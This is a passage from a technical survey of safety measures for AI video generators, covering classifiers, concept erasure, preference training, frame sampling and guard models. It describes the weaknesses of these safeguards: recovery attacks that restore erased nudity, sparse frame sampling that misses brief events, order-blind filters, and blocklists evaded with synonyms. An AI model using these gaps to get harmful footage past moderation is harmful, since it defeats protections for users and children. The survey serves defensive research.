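A separate age classifier checked images for people under 18 and text for references to minors. If a user uploaded a realistic picture of a child to animate, Sora rejected it. If the user only described a child in words, such as a girl eating ice cream, Sora could still make the video, but with much stricter limits on sexual, violent and self-harm content.

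OpenAI's output classifiers checked two frames per second of the finished video, and human reviewers provided another check. Such checks are harder when video is generated live. In Runway's tests, McDowell found that borderline prompts sometimes produced glimpses of prohibited adult nudity before the system stopped the stream. A half-second glimpse of an adult's nipple is a minor failure, but no glimpse of CSAM is acceptable. A live system should therefore check prompts before generating any video and refuse any that combine a child with a sexual element.

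US law requires online services to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once they know of it. The report lets investigators look for a real child who may be in danger, which blocking alone would not do. When a user uploads an abuse photograph, developers should therefore report it as well as block the request.

### Sora's under-18 classifier

OpenAI's 2024 test of its age classifier is no longer current, but few developers have published such a detailed breakdown. The company ran the classifier on 4,974 images in four groups. Its policy was to reject only images of realistic children, so flagging any other image was an error.

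| Group | Images | Flagged as a child | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic children | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.86% |
| Realistic adults | 1,370 | 36 | 2.63% |
| Fictitious children | 1,050 | 323 | 30.76% |
| Fictitious adults | 965 | 7 | 0.73% |

Recall is the share of realistic children that the classifier caught:

1,555 ÷ 1,589 = 97.86 percent.

Precision is the share of all flags that were correct:

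1,555 ÷ (1,555 + 36 + 323 + 7) = 1,555 ÷ 1,921 = 80.95 percent.

Cartoons, sketches and other fictitious children account for 323 of the 366 wrong flags. Without that group, precision would have been 97.3 percent. The classifier was good at telling children from adults but often mistook drawings for photographs. OpenAI also seems to have swapped the accuracy figures for the two adult groups in its published table. The table lists 99.28 percent for realistic adults, but the counts work out to 97.37 percent, so the classifier mistook realistic adults for children more often than the table suggests.

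A wrong flag might stop an animator from using a drawing of a schoolboy, which is annoying. A miss is more serious because it lets a realistic picture of a child through to the generator. The miss rate here is 34 of 1,589, or about 2.1%. A miss can lead to CSAM only if the sexual-content filters also fail, but a developer should still accept quite a few blocked cartoons to reduce the misses.

An average can also hide worse results for some children. OpenAI acknowledged research in which age-prediction models systematically underestimated the age of people from certain racial groups, but it published no results by group. A classifier that underestimates age for a group blocks more photographs of its adults because it treats them as children, while one that overestimates age leaves children from that group unprotected. If 200 of the 1,589 children belonged to one group and 20 of the 34 misses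 were among them, recall would be 90 percent for that group and 99 percent for everyone else, but the published figure would still be 97.86 percent.

Developers should therefore publish recall and false positives for each group, and separately for people close to 18. Telling a 6-year-old from a 40-year-old is easy, so a test set full of such pairs would make any classifier look more accurate than it is. A safety margin would also help for sexual content. British shops ask customers who look under 25 for identification before selling alcohol, although the legal age is 18. Similarly, a generator for adults could refuse explicit scenes with anyone who looks under 25. That would block many legitimate clips of young adults, but users can easily make invented characters older.

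### Why testers can't freely test for CSAM

Testers normally check whether a model will make forbidden content by trying to get it to do so. With CSAM, a successful test would produce illegal material, and the tester could be guilty of making and possessing it, even with good intentions. Developers also can't build an ordinary test set of abuse images, because keeping one would be illegal. OpenAI wrote that its testing for Sora followed Thorn's recommendations and complied with "legal restrictions", but it published no recall figure for CSAM comparable to its figure for realistic children.

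Each substitute measures part of the problem. Testers can switch off the generator and run prompts through the input filter to see which ones it would refuse. They can check separately whether a model can depict children in ordinary scenes and whether it can produce adult nudity. A model that can do both may be able to combine them, so a developer can treat the result as a warning and remove one ability. Organizations legally allowed to hold abuse material can test a classifier on it and return only the scores. None of these methods measures how often a complete system would fail against a determined offender.

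In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations, such as the IWF, to test whether models can generate CSAM, extreme pornography or NCII. Authorization is better than a general exemption for researchers, which an offender could use as an excuse. It still needs strict conditions, including named testers, secure computers and quick deletion of outputs, because a test could create a new abuse image of a real child whose pictures were in the training data.

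US federal law has long had only a narrow defense for people who possess fewer than three images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and promptly destroy them or report them to the police. That might protect a tester who produces one by accident, but not a company that runs thousands of prompts. Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim have proposed the PROACTIV AI Data Act, which would limit developers' liability when they follow federal guidance on screening training data for CSAM. The bill would make cleaning data before training legally safer, but would not authorize anyone to test the finished generator.

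## Training the generator: which text-model methods carry over

Developers of language models train their models to follow much of their written policy and use filters to catch what the training misses. Google and OpenAI have published far more about the filters around their video generators than about training the generators to follow rules. One likely reason is that the usual training methods rely on features of text that a video generator lacks.

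### What text alignment relies on

To teach a language model to refuse, a trainer writes a good refusal, perhaps two sentences that decline and offer an alternative, and the model learns to produce similar ones. A video generator can only learn to produce clips. *SafeSora* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes fine-tuning a diffusion model for safety and reports that even defining a refusal response was difficult. A developer could train the generator to return a title card reading "request declined", but it would have to draw the explanation as pixels, and the user would wait as long as for any other clip. A language model placed in front of the generator can refuse a request based on what it contains, but it can't catch gore that the generator adds without being asked.

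Text training also depends on comparisons that take little time and compute. A language model writes two answers in seconds and a rater skims them. For video, the developer has to generate two clips and someone has to watch both. Dai and colleagues tried replacing the raters with GPT-4o, which compared a few frames from each clip. It often disagreed with people about which clip was better, and its agreement with them fell toward chance as it received more frames. Today's models can judge video better than a 2024 model limited to still frames, but the developer still has to generate the clips. Putting a language model in front of the video generator allows quick comparisons of prompts, but not of clips.

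A language model can also work through a policy and its exceptions before it answers. A denoising network has no step for checking a request against, for example, a clause about labeled reconstructions of past events. A language model placed in front of the generator can apply that clause to the prompt, the uploads and the earlier edits, but its decision reaches the generator only as another prompt. If that prompt specifies a bloodless duel, the generator may still add blood.

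Finally, developers can use a language model to put clarifying questions to the user before the generator runs. Dai and colleagues found that many real prompts had too little detail to use directly, such as "Generate a war video", which doesn't specify a scene, characters or action.

Most text-alignment methods for handling requests therefore require no change to the generator. Training the generator matters mainly for controlling what appears in the footage.

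### Filtering the training data

Google's report on Veo doesn't give the number of clips removed by its safety filtering or compare the model with one trained on unfiltered data, so outsiders can't tell how much the filtering achieved.

Filtering should work best for content that a model can't piece together from other material. Gaps in what a model can depict can limit misuse. In Google's tests, for example, Veo 3 could not accurately render radiation shielding, nuclear implosion systems or missile launches, so Google concluded that the model would not meaningfully help someone trying to cause harm with them. Google doesn't attribute these gaps to filtering, and accurate footage of implosion systems is scarce anyway.

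Violence is much easier for a model to assemble from other concepts. A model that has learned kitchen knives, red paint, frightened faces and people falling over has most of what it needs to generate a stabbing. A developer could remove those concepts as well, but the model would then lose the ability to generate cooking lessons and much slapstick comedy.

Changing a clip's caption removes less of what the model learns than removing the clip. If a developer replaces the caption "bleeding soldier" with "man in uniform on the ground", the model links the word "bleeding" to the wound less strongly but still learns what the wound looks like. Filtering also can't enforce rules about consent, because a faked clip of a colleague uses the same knowledge of faces and movement as any other clip of a person, and the user supplies the colleague's likeness later by uploading a photograph.

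### Steering each denoising step

Developers can also steer generation by changing the formula that exaggerates a prompt's effect, known as classifier-free guidance. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models*, write it as:

v_guided = v(x, ∅) + s · [v(x, c) − v(x, ∅)]

Here x is the noisy latent at the current step, c is the prompt, ∅ is an empty prompt and s is the guidance scale. The network outputs a velocity v, which combines the noise and the clean video and gives the direction of the sampler's next step.

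The simplest way to push away from an unwanted concept n is negative prompting, which puts n in place of the empty prompt:

v_guided = v(x, n) + s · [v(x, c) − v(x, n)]

This works poorly when the prompt itself asks for the concept, because the formula then adds the concept about s times through c and subtracts it s − 1 times through n, which leaves roughly one copy. *CleanVideo* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the method against nudity. The share of clips with nudity rose from 20.3 to 22.7 percent on the open-weight model CogVideoX-2B and fell only from 26.8 to 24.6 percent on HunyuanVideo.

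Liu and Zhang subtract a more specific term. For the prompt "a man kicks a door", their method MUTE runs the network once normally and once with the word "kicks" neutralized. The difference, d, estimates what that word contributes. A gate M, between 0 and 1, is largest where d is largest, and α sets the strength:

v_final = v_guided − s · α · M · d

Suppose that at one step, for a single number in the latent near the man's leg, the network returns 0.2 with no prompt, 0.5 with the full prompt and 0.4 with "kicks" neutralized, and s is 6. Ordinary guidance gives 0.2 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.0. With d = 0.1, M = 1 and α = 1, the correction lowers this to 1.4, the value guidance would give for the neutralized prompt. Liu and Zhang set α to 5, which lowers it further, to −1.0, because other words in the prompt can carry traces of the kick. On the wall behind the man, d is close to zero, so the value barely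 changes.

MUTE was tested on 20 violent actions, using an automatic score for how strongly a clip shows the action. On Wan2.1, MUTE lowered the score by 1.24 points on average, compared with 0.24 for negative prompting. On CogVideoX-2B, it lowered the score only from 0.90 to 0.61, and the score for shooting went up. In a blind comparison on Wan2.1, 17 volunteers judged MUTE better at suppressing the action in 57.9 percent of cases and its closest rival better in 12.1 percent.

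On a subset of five actions, replacing d with a random direction of the same size still lowered the score by 1.19 points, compared with 1.84 for the real method. Almost two-thirds of the measured effect might therefore come simply from disturbing the video. MUTE also adds about 47 percent to the generation time, and it acts only if it finds a listed word, so it would miss a prompt that says the man "plants his boot in the door."

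### Learning from preferences

The standard way to teach a language model people's preferences is to train a reward model on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer, then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, explains that this takes a lot of computation because every update needs fresh samples from the current model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model and learns directly from the stored pairs, which suits video because generating fresh samples takes so much computation.

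DPO needs to know how likely a model is to produce each answer, which is hard to calculate for a diffusion model. The diffusion version, by Wallace and colleagues, uses the denoising error instead. The software adds noise to the preferred clip and the rejected clip, then has both the model in training and a frozen copy of the original estimate that noise. Let Δ_w be the new model's squared error minus the original's on the preferred clip, and Δ_l the same difference on the rejected clip. Leaving out constants, the loss is

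L = −log σ(−β · (Δ_w − Δ_l))

averaged over many pairs and noise levels. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to the gap. The loss falls when the model gets better at the preferred clip relative to the rejected one.

The loss depends only on the gap, which is the change in the model's error on the preferred clip minus the change on the rejected one, so the model can lower its loss while getting worse at both. If its error rises by 0.1 on the preferred clip and by 0.5 on the rejected one, the gap is −0.4. If its error falls by 0.1 on the preferred clip and rises by 0.1 on the rejected one, the gap is −0.2, so the first outcome has the lower loss even though the second is better for the preferred clip. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) identified this fault in image models in *Diffusion-SDPO*. Their remedy weakens the push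 away from the rejected sample whenever it would harm the preferred one.

Preference data for video safety began with SafeSora. Dai and colleagues collected 14,711 prompts, 57,333 generated videos and 51,691 comparisons by human raters, who judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. This made sense because the clip that followed a harmful request better was often the more harmful one. On potentially harmful prompts, the two judgments favored different clips 53.39 percent of the time.

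The team then trained a model to predict each judgment. The harmlessness model agreed with raters on 72.41 percent of pairs and the helpfulness model on 65.29 percent. Rather than use DPO, they generated several clips per prompt, chose the best by a weighted sum of the two scores, and fine-tuned the generator on the chosen clips. Helpfulness clearly improved, but harmlessness barely changed. Dai and colleagues also noticed that when open models produced harmless videos from harmful prompts, it was mostly because they had failed to follow the instructions. Current generators follow prompts much better, so this accidental protection has probably shrunk.

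A comparison also can't express a ban. If both clips in a pair show a beheading, training still favors the less bloody one. Developers can't legally build pairs for CSAM. Preference training seems better suited to choosing defaults. A developer could collect pairs for innocent prompts such as Google's "civil conflict" and have raters prefer the clip without unrequested gore.

The same training is easier to apply to a language model that rewrites prompts before they reach the video generator. *VPO* (2025) trains such a rewriter with DPO, using two kinds of feedback. A language model judges whether the rewritten prompt is safe and true to the user's intent, and a video reward model scores the quality of the resulting clip. Because the safety feedback covers only the text, the rewriter learns to avoid dangerous wording but gets no safety signal when a harmless prompt produces a disturbing clip.

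### Erasing a concept from the model

Concept erasure aims to remove one ability, such as depicting nudity, and leave the others intact. Some methods intervene during generation without changing the weights. *VideoEraser* (2025) uses this approach to erase objects, artistic styles, celebrities and explicit content. Other methods, such as *T2VUnlearning* (2025), fine-tune the generator.

Facchiano, Saravalle and colleagues (2025), in *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector*, adapted an idea from language models, in which researchers had found a single direction in the model's internal numbers that controls refusal. They begin with five pairs of prompts that differ only in the unwanted concept, such as "a naked woman with blonde hair" and "a woman with blonde hair". They record the network's internal activations for each prompt, subtract the safe ones from the unsafe ones, and average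 the differences to get a vector r. For any new activation x, they then remove the part that points along r:

x_new = x − λ · (x · r / |r|²) · r

If x contains nothing of the concept, x · r is zero and x doesn't change. Setting λ = 1 removes the whole component, and larger values corrupt the picture. Because nudity overlaps with harmless concepts such as "woman", the team also uses neutral prompts to narrow the direction before removing it. They then build the subtraction into the network's weights, so it adds no time during generation.

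The edited generator changes what the video shows instead of refusing the prompt, so "refusal vector" is a misleading name. When prompted for Queen Elizabeth II waving to a crowd, it showed someone else waving. When prompted for a toddler climbing onto a window ledge on the 20th floor, it added a railing. Silent substitutions like these also make Sora's prompt rewriting questionable, but here they are harder to disclose because they happen inside the network. A language model that receives the prompt before the generator does would have to warn the user in advance that the generator can't show the Queen.

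CleanVideo freezes the original weights and adds small trained modules that replace an unwanted concept, such as nudity, with something harmless, such as a swimsuit. Three gates control how strongly the modules intervene, based on the prompt, the denoising stage and what is forming in each part of the picture. All three have to be open, so the word "beach" in a prompt should not trigger a change by itself.

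| Method | Models | Unsafe clips before and after | Effect on quality | Unsafe clips under recovery attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal vector | Open-Sora | 48.9% → 12.6% | Video distance score 164.5 → 160.4 (lower is better) | Not in the main experiments |
| Refusal vector | ZeroScope | 68.1% → 9.9% | Video distance score 69.4 → 69.0 | Not in the main experiments |
| CleanVideo | CogVideoX-2B, CogVideoX-5B, HunyuanVideo | 20.3% → 1.7%, 20.4% → 2.6%, 26.8% → 7.5% | Object score on CogVideoX-2B 88.5 → 87.9 | 22% and 28% |
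| T2VUnlearning | The same three | 20.3% → 7.5%, 20.4% → 3.6%, 26.8% → 17.8% | Object score 88.5 → 79.8 | 27% and 33% |
| VideoEraser | The same three | 20.3% → 10.8%, 20.4% → 7.7%, 26.8% → 14.4% | Object score 88.5 → 81.2 | 31% and 42% |

The refusal-vector figures average several kinds of content, while the others cover only nudity. The object score measures whether harmless prompts still produce recognizable objects. Liao and colleagues ran all the tests in the last three rows, including those of competing methods. They ran the two recovery attacks on CogVideoX-2B with 100 prompts chosen to produce nudity. The unmodified model produced nudity in 47 and 61 percent of clips.

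CleanVideo has the best results, but its test clips were only 17 frames long, less than a second at 24 frames per second. Liao and colleagues also chose concepts with an obvious harmless replacement and excluded violent actions. On 12 prompts for static gore, CleanVideo reduced the share of clips showing it from 91 to 35 percent. *FADE* (2026), a newer method, can erase up to 30 concepts at once and handles clips of up to 81 frames, still much shorter than the 30-second clips that MAGI-2 makes.

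Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) found in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* that a concept separates from other content more clearly at some layers than at others, so removing it at the wrong layer also damages content the developer wants to keep. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, treat concept erasure as an explicit trade-off between removing the concept and preserving quality.

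The wording of the target prompt also matters. When Liao and colleagues erased chainsaws, chainsaws remained in 6.8 percent of frames after training toward "a man in the forest", but in 28.3 percent after training toward "a man in the forest without chainsaw". A prompt rewriter would probably also do better to omit a forbidden object than to say it should be absent.

### Whether erased concepts return

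A model that no longer shows nudity on request may still contain everything it needs to generate it. *PROBE* (Xie, Zhang and Liu, 2026) tested this by changing only the model's input and leaving the weights frozen, so if nudity came back, the ability to generate it must already have been in the model. The table gives the percentage of nudity detected after erasure and after the recovery test.

| Model | No erasure | Negative prompting | SAFREE | T2VUnlearning |
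|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 56.1 | 42.8 → 56.2 | 35.2 → 56.2 | 19.6 → 28.9 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 56.1 | 47.1 → 61.8 | 38.5 → 58.3 | 11.1 → 12.4 |
| Wan2.2-5B | 67.3 | 56.1 → 65.3 | 45.8 → 51.7 | 18.6 → 31.3 |

Negative prompting and SAFREE, which adjusts the network's attention during generation, gave almost no lasting protection on the two CogVideoX models. Fine-tuning with T2VUnlearning resisted recovery much better, especially on CogVideoX-5B. Faces were sometimes harder to recover than nudity. For example, the recovery test did not bring back Donald Trump's face after T2VUnlearning removed it from CogVideoX-5B.

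Some concepts also reappeared over the course of a clip. With negative prompting and SAFREE, nudity scores rose gradually from frame to frame even when no one tried to recover the concept. A developer who checks only the opening frames would miss this, and longer clips leave more time for it to happen.

Guidance amplifies whatever signal an edit leaves behind, which helps explain why a small remainder matters. Suppose an edit removes 80 percent of a concept's signal and the guidance scale is 6. Guidance multiplies the remaining fifth by 6, to 1.2 times the strength of the original signal before guidance. Liu and Zhang's results are consistent with this. They adapted a well-known method for erasing concepts from image models to six violent actions. Training reduced the method's own error measure by about 97 percent, yet the actions weakened only modestly, and punching and slapping became more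 pronounced.

The recovery test requires more access than a hosted service gives its users, so erasure can be a useful extra layer behind an API, but it protects an open-weight model much less. Facchiano and colleagues recommend their weight edit for open-weight models because users can't simply switch it off, but they can still train the model further. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that CleanVideo is easier to defeat, since anyone with the code can delete the added modules. Neither method was among the three in the PROBE tests.

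### Harm that lies in the order of events

Suppose two clips each show a woman at a café table, a man tipping powder into her glass, the woman drinking, and the woman walking away. In the first, he adds the powder while she watches, and she drinks it and leaves. He has probably given her a cold remedy. In the second, she walks away, he adds the powder while she is gone, and she returns and drinks. He has spiked her drink. A rule against making light of drink spiking should block only the second clip, although both contain the same moments in a different order.

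Erasure is poorly suited to this case. It requires a contrast between a prompt with the concept and one without, but both clips contain the woman, the man, the glass and the powder. Erasing any of these would ruin ordinary café scenes without helping the developer enforce the rule.

The remaining difference is timing, which the network uses for all movement. Liu and Zhang collapsed the signal that marks each frame's position in time in Wan2.1. The unwanted action disappeared, but so did nearly all other movement, including the camera's. Because the network processes the frames together, its later layers may represent a relation between events, such as "she was away when he did it". But all 20 of Liu and Zhang's targets were single actions, such as kicking, and isolating a relation between several events would be harder.

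Facchiano and colleagues reduced unsafe clips in the "Sequential Action Risk" category from 41.8 to 9.1 percent, which seems to contradict this. However, GPT-4o judged those videos frame by frame, and their example, the toddler on the ledge, looks dangerous in a single frame. The result shows only that the method can remove visibly dangerous situations, not those that are dangerous because of the order of events. For the spiked drink, the system needs a component that evaluates the whole sequence, such as a language model that checks the prompt or a check on the finished clip.

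### Would a unified model bring text methods back?

Gemini Omni may offer a way around many of these problems. If one model can handle text, pictures, sound and video, developers could use methods that already work for language models to train it to refuse in words, reason about the policy and ask questions.

Combining the language model and the generator into one model would help with judging requests. The model that judged the request would also have processed the uploaded video and every earlier edit, and no separate rewriter could remove a politician's name before the check. But a language model placed in front of the generator already provides most of these benefits, so combining them would improve a part of the system that already works fairly well.

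The footage is a harder problem, because training on text doesn't guarantee that the frames will match the reasoning. A unified model could reason correctly that a duel should be bloodless and then generate a bloody one. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin et al., 2026) still lists poor instruction following and unsafe content among the main problems of video models. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Omni Flash has trouble with complex motion and with staying fully consistent through edits. Preference training would also remain expensive, since someone has to generate and judge the clips.

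Omni isn't yet a clear test of the idea either. Google DeepMind's May 2026 model card lists video with audio as Omni Flash's only output. By that description, the model can't decline requests in text, so the app around it has to. Google also restricted speech editing, although a model that reliably applied a written consent rule could have allowed the honest edits.

A convincing test would turn off the external filters and compare a unified model before and after safety training, counting violations in the footage as well as refusals in text. No developer discussed here has published such a comparison. Google tested Veo on its safety datasets with the recommended filters on and reported that its measures "effectively reduced" violations, but gave no figures. The Omni Flash card describes automated tests, human red-teaming and a safety review before release, but contains no safety results.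 OpenAI's percentages for Sora 2 are more informative, but they measure the output checks, so a generator that constantly produced forbidden clips could still score well if those checks caught them.

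## Filtering prompts and finished videos

Training can't yet make a video generator follow a written policy reliably, so developers filter both its prompts and its outputs. Checks on the finished video tend to be slower and more expensive than checks on the prompt, but they catch violations that prompt checks miss. OpenAI has published a fairly full account of how it filters prompts and outputs for Sora 2 and its image generator.

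### Before generation

A blocklist of forbidden words and phrases takes almost no computing power to check, less than any other filter, and a developer can add a new slang term within minutes. To build the blocklist for the first Sora, OpenAI drew on its lists for the image generator DALL·E and on the results of early users. But a blocklist doesn't account for context, so an entry for "shoot" would block a fashion shoot as well as a murder. A user can also avoid it with a synonym, a misspelling or another language.

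A prompt classifier evaluates the whole sentence. OpenAI's developer page *Moderation* describes a free classifier that scores text and images from 0 to 1 in 13 categories. In the sample result, it flags a frame from a war film, scoring it 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. A filmmaking tool should allow that frame, so its developer would have to ignore the flag and set a separate threshold, perhaps blocking only scores above 0.7 for graphic violence. OpenAI warns that customers may need to recalibrate such thresholds when it updates the model.

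The classifier also doesn't process audio, and seven of its categories work only on text. One of these is sexual content involving minors, so a picture submitted without text always scores 0 in that category. A developer who took the 0 to mean the picture was safe would let dangerous uploads through. OpenAI used this classifier for Sora too, but added hash matching and separate child-safety classifiers.

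Separate checks on text and images can miss harmful combinations such as Google's pig example, so a filter also has to consider them together. For Sora, OpenAI customized a GPT model to check the prompt, the uploads and the output in one call. This takes far more computation than a word search, but the check can run while the generator works. Two of the guard models compared in *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark of mixed requests, accepted only text, so they could not check the pictures or videos in a request.

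In OpenAI's 2024 test on nudity and suggestive content, the input filters caught 97.25 percent of about 200 violating samples. The complete system caught 97.59 percent, so the output checks caught roughly one more clip. Output checks would matter more in a test of innocent prompts that lead to violating footage, because nothing in those prompts would trigger an input filter.

### After generation

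For Sora 2, OpenAI ran video frames, a transcript of the speech and a written description of the scene through its safety models. A frame classifier can detect a wound, and a transcript can reveal a threat spoken over footage of a calm landscape. The description lets a text model assess the scene much as it would assess a prompt.

Descriptions leave a lot out, though. In *UNIVID*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how many of the rule-breaking events in a video a model mentions in its caption. Their own model, built for moderation at ByteDance, mentioned 54.3 percent, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned 55.1 percent. GPT-4.1 mentioned only 36.1 percent, partly because commercial models sometimes refused to describe a video. Captions give human reviewers a readable reason for a decision, but a filter that relied on them alone would miss many violations.

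According to *KidsNanny* (2026), image classifiers also can't detect a threat that appears as text on an otherwise innocent picture. The KidsNanny system screens an image in 11.7 milliseconds, or in 120 milliseconds if it also extracts the text and passes it to a language model. Checking the 240 frames of a ten-second clip one after another would therefore take about 3 seconds without the text step and about 29 seconds with it.

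The last layer is a reasoning monitor, a model that works through the written policy before it gives a verdict. OpenAI trained Sora 2's monitor to reason about its content policies and used it to block clips that had passed the input filters. Such a monitor should handle exceptions better than a simple classifier, since it can consider, for example, whether a wound appears in a first-aid lesson. It also takes longer, because it generates its reasoning first.

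OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) shows how a prompt filter and a reasoning monitor work together, although only for still images. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images, used a grading model to identify which results broke the rules, and counted how many of those each layer would have caught. It tested an instant mode and a thinking mode, in which the system reasons about the request before it generates an image.

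| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Prompt filter caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Image monitor caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| At least one layer caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Both layers missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The two layers are worth running together because they mostly miss different images. In instant mode, the prompt filter missed 22.8 percent of the violations and the monitor missed 12.7 percent. If these misses were unrelated, about 2.9 percent of the violations, or 20 images, would get past both layers. The actual number was 27, only a little more than chance would produce.

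The layers caught a smaller share of violations in thinking mode than in instant mode. In thinking mode, the model turns many harmful requests into safe pictures, so fewer violations reach the monitor, and those that do are probably harder to recognize. Uncaught violations made up 0.9 percent of all images generated in instant mode and 0.8 percent in thinking mode. A developer who improves the generator may therefore see a filter's recall fall even though users are no less safe. The published results don't include the share of harmless images that the layers wrongly blocked, so they don't show how much the layers interfere with legitimate work.

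### How many frames to check

To save computing power, OpenAI checked only a sample of frames from Sora's output in 2024, two per second for child safety and one per second for deceptive election content. For a ten-second clip at 24 frames per second, checking two frames per second means checking 20 frames instead of 240, which takes one-twelfth of the computing power.

Suppose something forbidden appears for d seconds at a random moment, and the filter checks r evenly spaced frames per second. If the event is shorter than the gap between samples, then

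chance of sampling the event = d × r.

If an event lasts a quarter of a second, the chance that a sampled frame shows it is 0.25 × 2 = 50 percent at two frames per second and 25 percent at one. A better classifier doesn't help when no sampled frame shows the event. At four frames per second, the samples are a quarter of a second apart, so one always lands in the event.

More samples also create more chances for a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless frame with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n frames is

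1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table applies both formulas to a ten-second clip and a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent per frame.

| Frames checked per second | Frames checked | Chance of not sampling a quarter-second event | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 75% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 40 | 0% | 3.9% |
| 24 | 240 | 0% | 21.3% |

A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless frame in 1,000 would thus block about 21 percent of harmless clips if it checked every frame and blocked a clip after a single flag. In practice the errors aren't independent. A red scarf that looks like blood in one frame will probably look like blood in the next, so false alarms cluster in a few clips and the real rate should be lower. Misses cluster too, so if the classifier doesn't recognize a wound in one frame, checking nine more will hardly help.

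A developer could require a filter to flag two neighboring sampled frames before it blocks a clip. If the filter samples 24 frames per second, a quarter-second event fills about six frames, so the filter has several chances to confirm it. At two frames per second, the event can never appear in two samples, so the filter would always miss it. The rule is also wrong for child safety, where one flagged frame should be enough to hold the clip for a slower check.

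*SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) samples frames unevenly. A small network divides the video into events, and a larger guard model examines one frame from each. A long, static shot therefore uses only one frame, and a brief attack can get its own. This works only if the small network detects the start of a new event, and even then the chosen frame may show the moment before the blow.

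### Harm that no single frame shows

Sampling more frames doesn't help when every frame is harmless on its own. The two café clips discussed earlier, for example, show the same moments in different orders. A simple frame filter scores each frame and flags the clip if the highest score passes a threshold. The highest score is the same in any order, so the filter can't allow one clip and block the other.

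*The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026) proves this for a wider group of filters. Some video checkers convert each frame into a list of numbers and then combine the lists with an operation that ignores order, such as averaging. If two clips contain the same frames in different orders, the final classifier receives identical input for both, so a larger classifier or more training data can't help it tell them apart. The proof doesn't cover models that track each frame's position. Those models can in principle distinguish the clips, but they still have to learn which sequences are harmful.

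Prompts have the same problem. *TrajShield* (2026) distinguishes risks that are obvious from the text from those that appear only as the video unfolds. A prompt about a man who stirs a woman's drink while she is away contains no word that belongs on a blocklist. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tutorial on building a dangerous device, in which each step may look like ordinary handiwork.

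Sound causes a similar problem, because a transcript leaves out screams, breaking bones and a hostile tone. *AudioGuard* (2026) reports that general audio models often recognized a harmful topic from the words but failed to detect a child's or a celebrity's voice. A sexual sentence is far more serious in a child's voice than in an adult's, so a filter needs to identify both the words and the type of speaker. The AudioGuard system uses one model to analyze the raw sound and another to judge the words, then combines their findings with explicit rules.

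*Beyond the Explicit* (2026) turns the soundtrack into three texts: a transcript, a description of the speaker's emotion and a description of the background sounds. A language model can then compare them and detect, for instance, that a friendly sentence sounds like a threat. This method is easier to add to an existing system because the final check still works on text, but the check can't use anything the descriptions omit.

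### Guard models that take a written policy

An ordinary classifier learns its categories during training, so changing a rule requires collecting new examples and retraining it. Some newer guard models receive the policy as text along with the video, so a developer could in theory edit a sentence to make a change like Runway's decision to accept sword fights.

Long policies slow these models down, and rules near the end can get more weight than the others. Chen and colleagues designed their guard model, also called SafeWatch, to process the rules in parallel, as if they were all at the same position in the text. For each rule, the model keeps the parts of the picture that seem most relevant. It could discard 90 percent of the visual data with less than a 1 percent loss in performance. The researchers built a dataset of 2 million real and generated videos for training and testing. Several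 AI models debated the labels, and people checked samples.

In *SAFELENS*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) found many wrong labels in this collection. They trained their own system, SafeLens, on 48,000 selected examples, 2.4 percent of the original number. It first runs a small classifier, which takes about 0.04 seconds per video, and accepts the result if the classifier is at least 90 percent confident. Otherwise a slower stage captions the frames and reasons through the policy, which takes about 5 seconds. The average was 1.76 seconds per video, which implies that about a third of the videos needed the slower stage.

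OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni also process sound. To build OmniGuard, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) had larger models write explanations for more than 210,000 safety judgments, then trained smaller models to reproduce both the judgments and the explanations. GuardReasoner-Omni's training began similarly, then continued with reinforcement learning on difficult cases. The reward penalized long reasoning only when the answer was correct. This cut the average response from about 280 tokens to 177 and slightly improved the results.

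The table gives the video results each team reported for its own system. F1 combines precision and recall into one score out of 100, which is low if either is low.

| Guard model | Accepts sound | Training data | Result on video |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeWatch-8B | No | Drawn from 2 million videos | 72.0% accuracy on generated videos |
| SafeLens | No | 48,000 videos | 76.7% accuracy on generated videos |
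| OmniGuard-7B | Yes | Over 210,000 samples of all kinds | F1 of 90.9 on SafeWatch's videos and 71.8 on SafeSora |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | Yes | 181,000 samples of all kinds | Average F1 of 81.2, with 57.9 on SafeSora |

These scores don't form a ranking because the tests differ. In its developers' test, OmniGuard-7B correctly sorted 85.7 percent of SafeWatch's test videos into safe and unsafe. Nahin and colleagues tested it only on generated videos and also required the right category, and its accuracy was 47.5 percent. SafeWatch scored 59.5 percent in the same test, well below its developers' figure. A wrong category does little damage if a service blocks every violation, but a service that closes accounts for some violations and adds a warning screen for others needs the right category.

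A filter with high average accuracy can also block many safe videos. SafeLens's fast stage passed 87.6 percent of the safe videos. Adding the slower reasoning stage caught more violations but lowered that figure to 79.5 percent, so the complete system wrongly flagged about one safe video in five, which would be intolerable in a filmmaking tool. GPT-5.4 had a lower average accuracy, 59.1 percent, but it passed 90.8 percent of the safe videos and was much better at recognizing violence.

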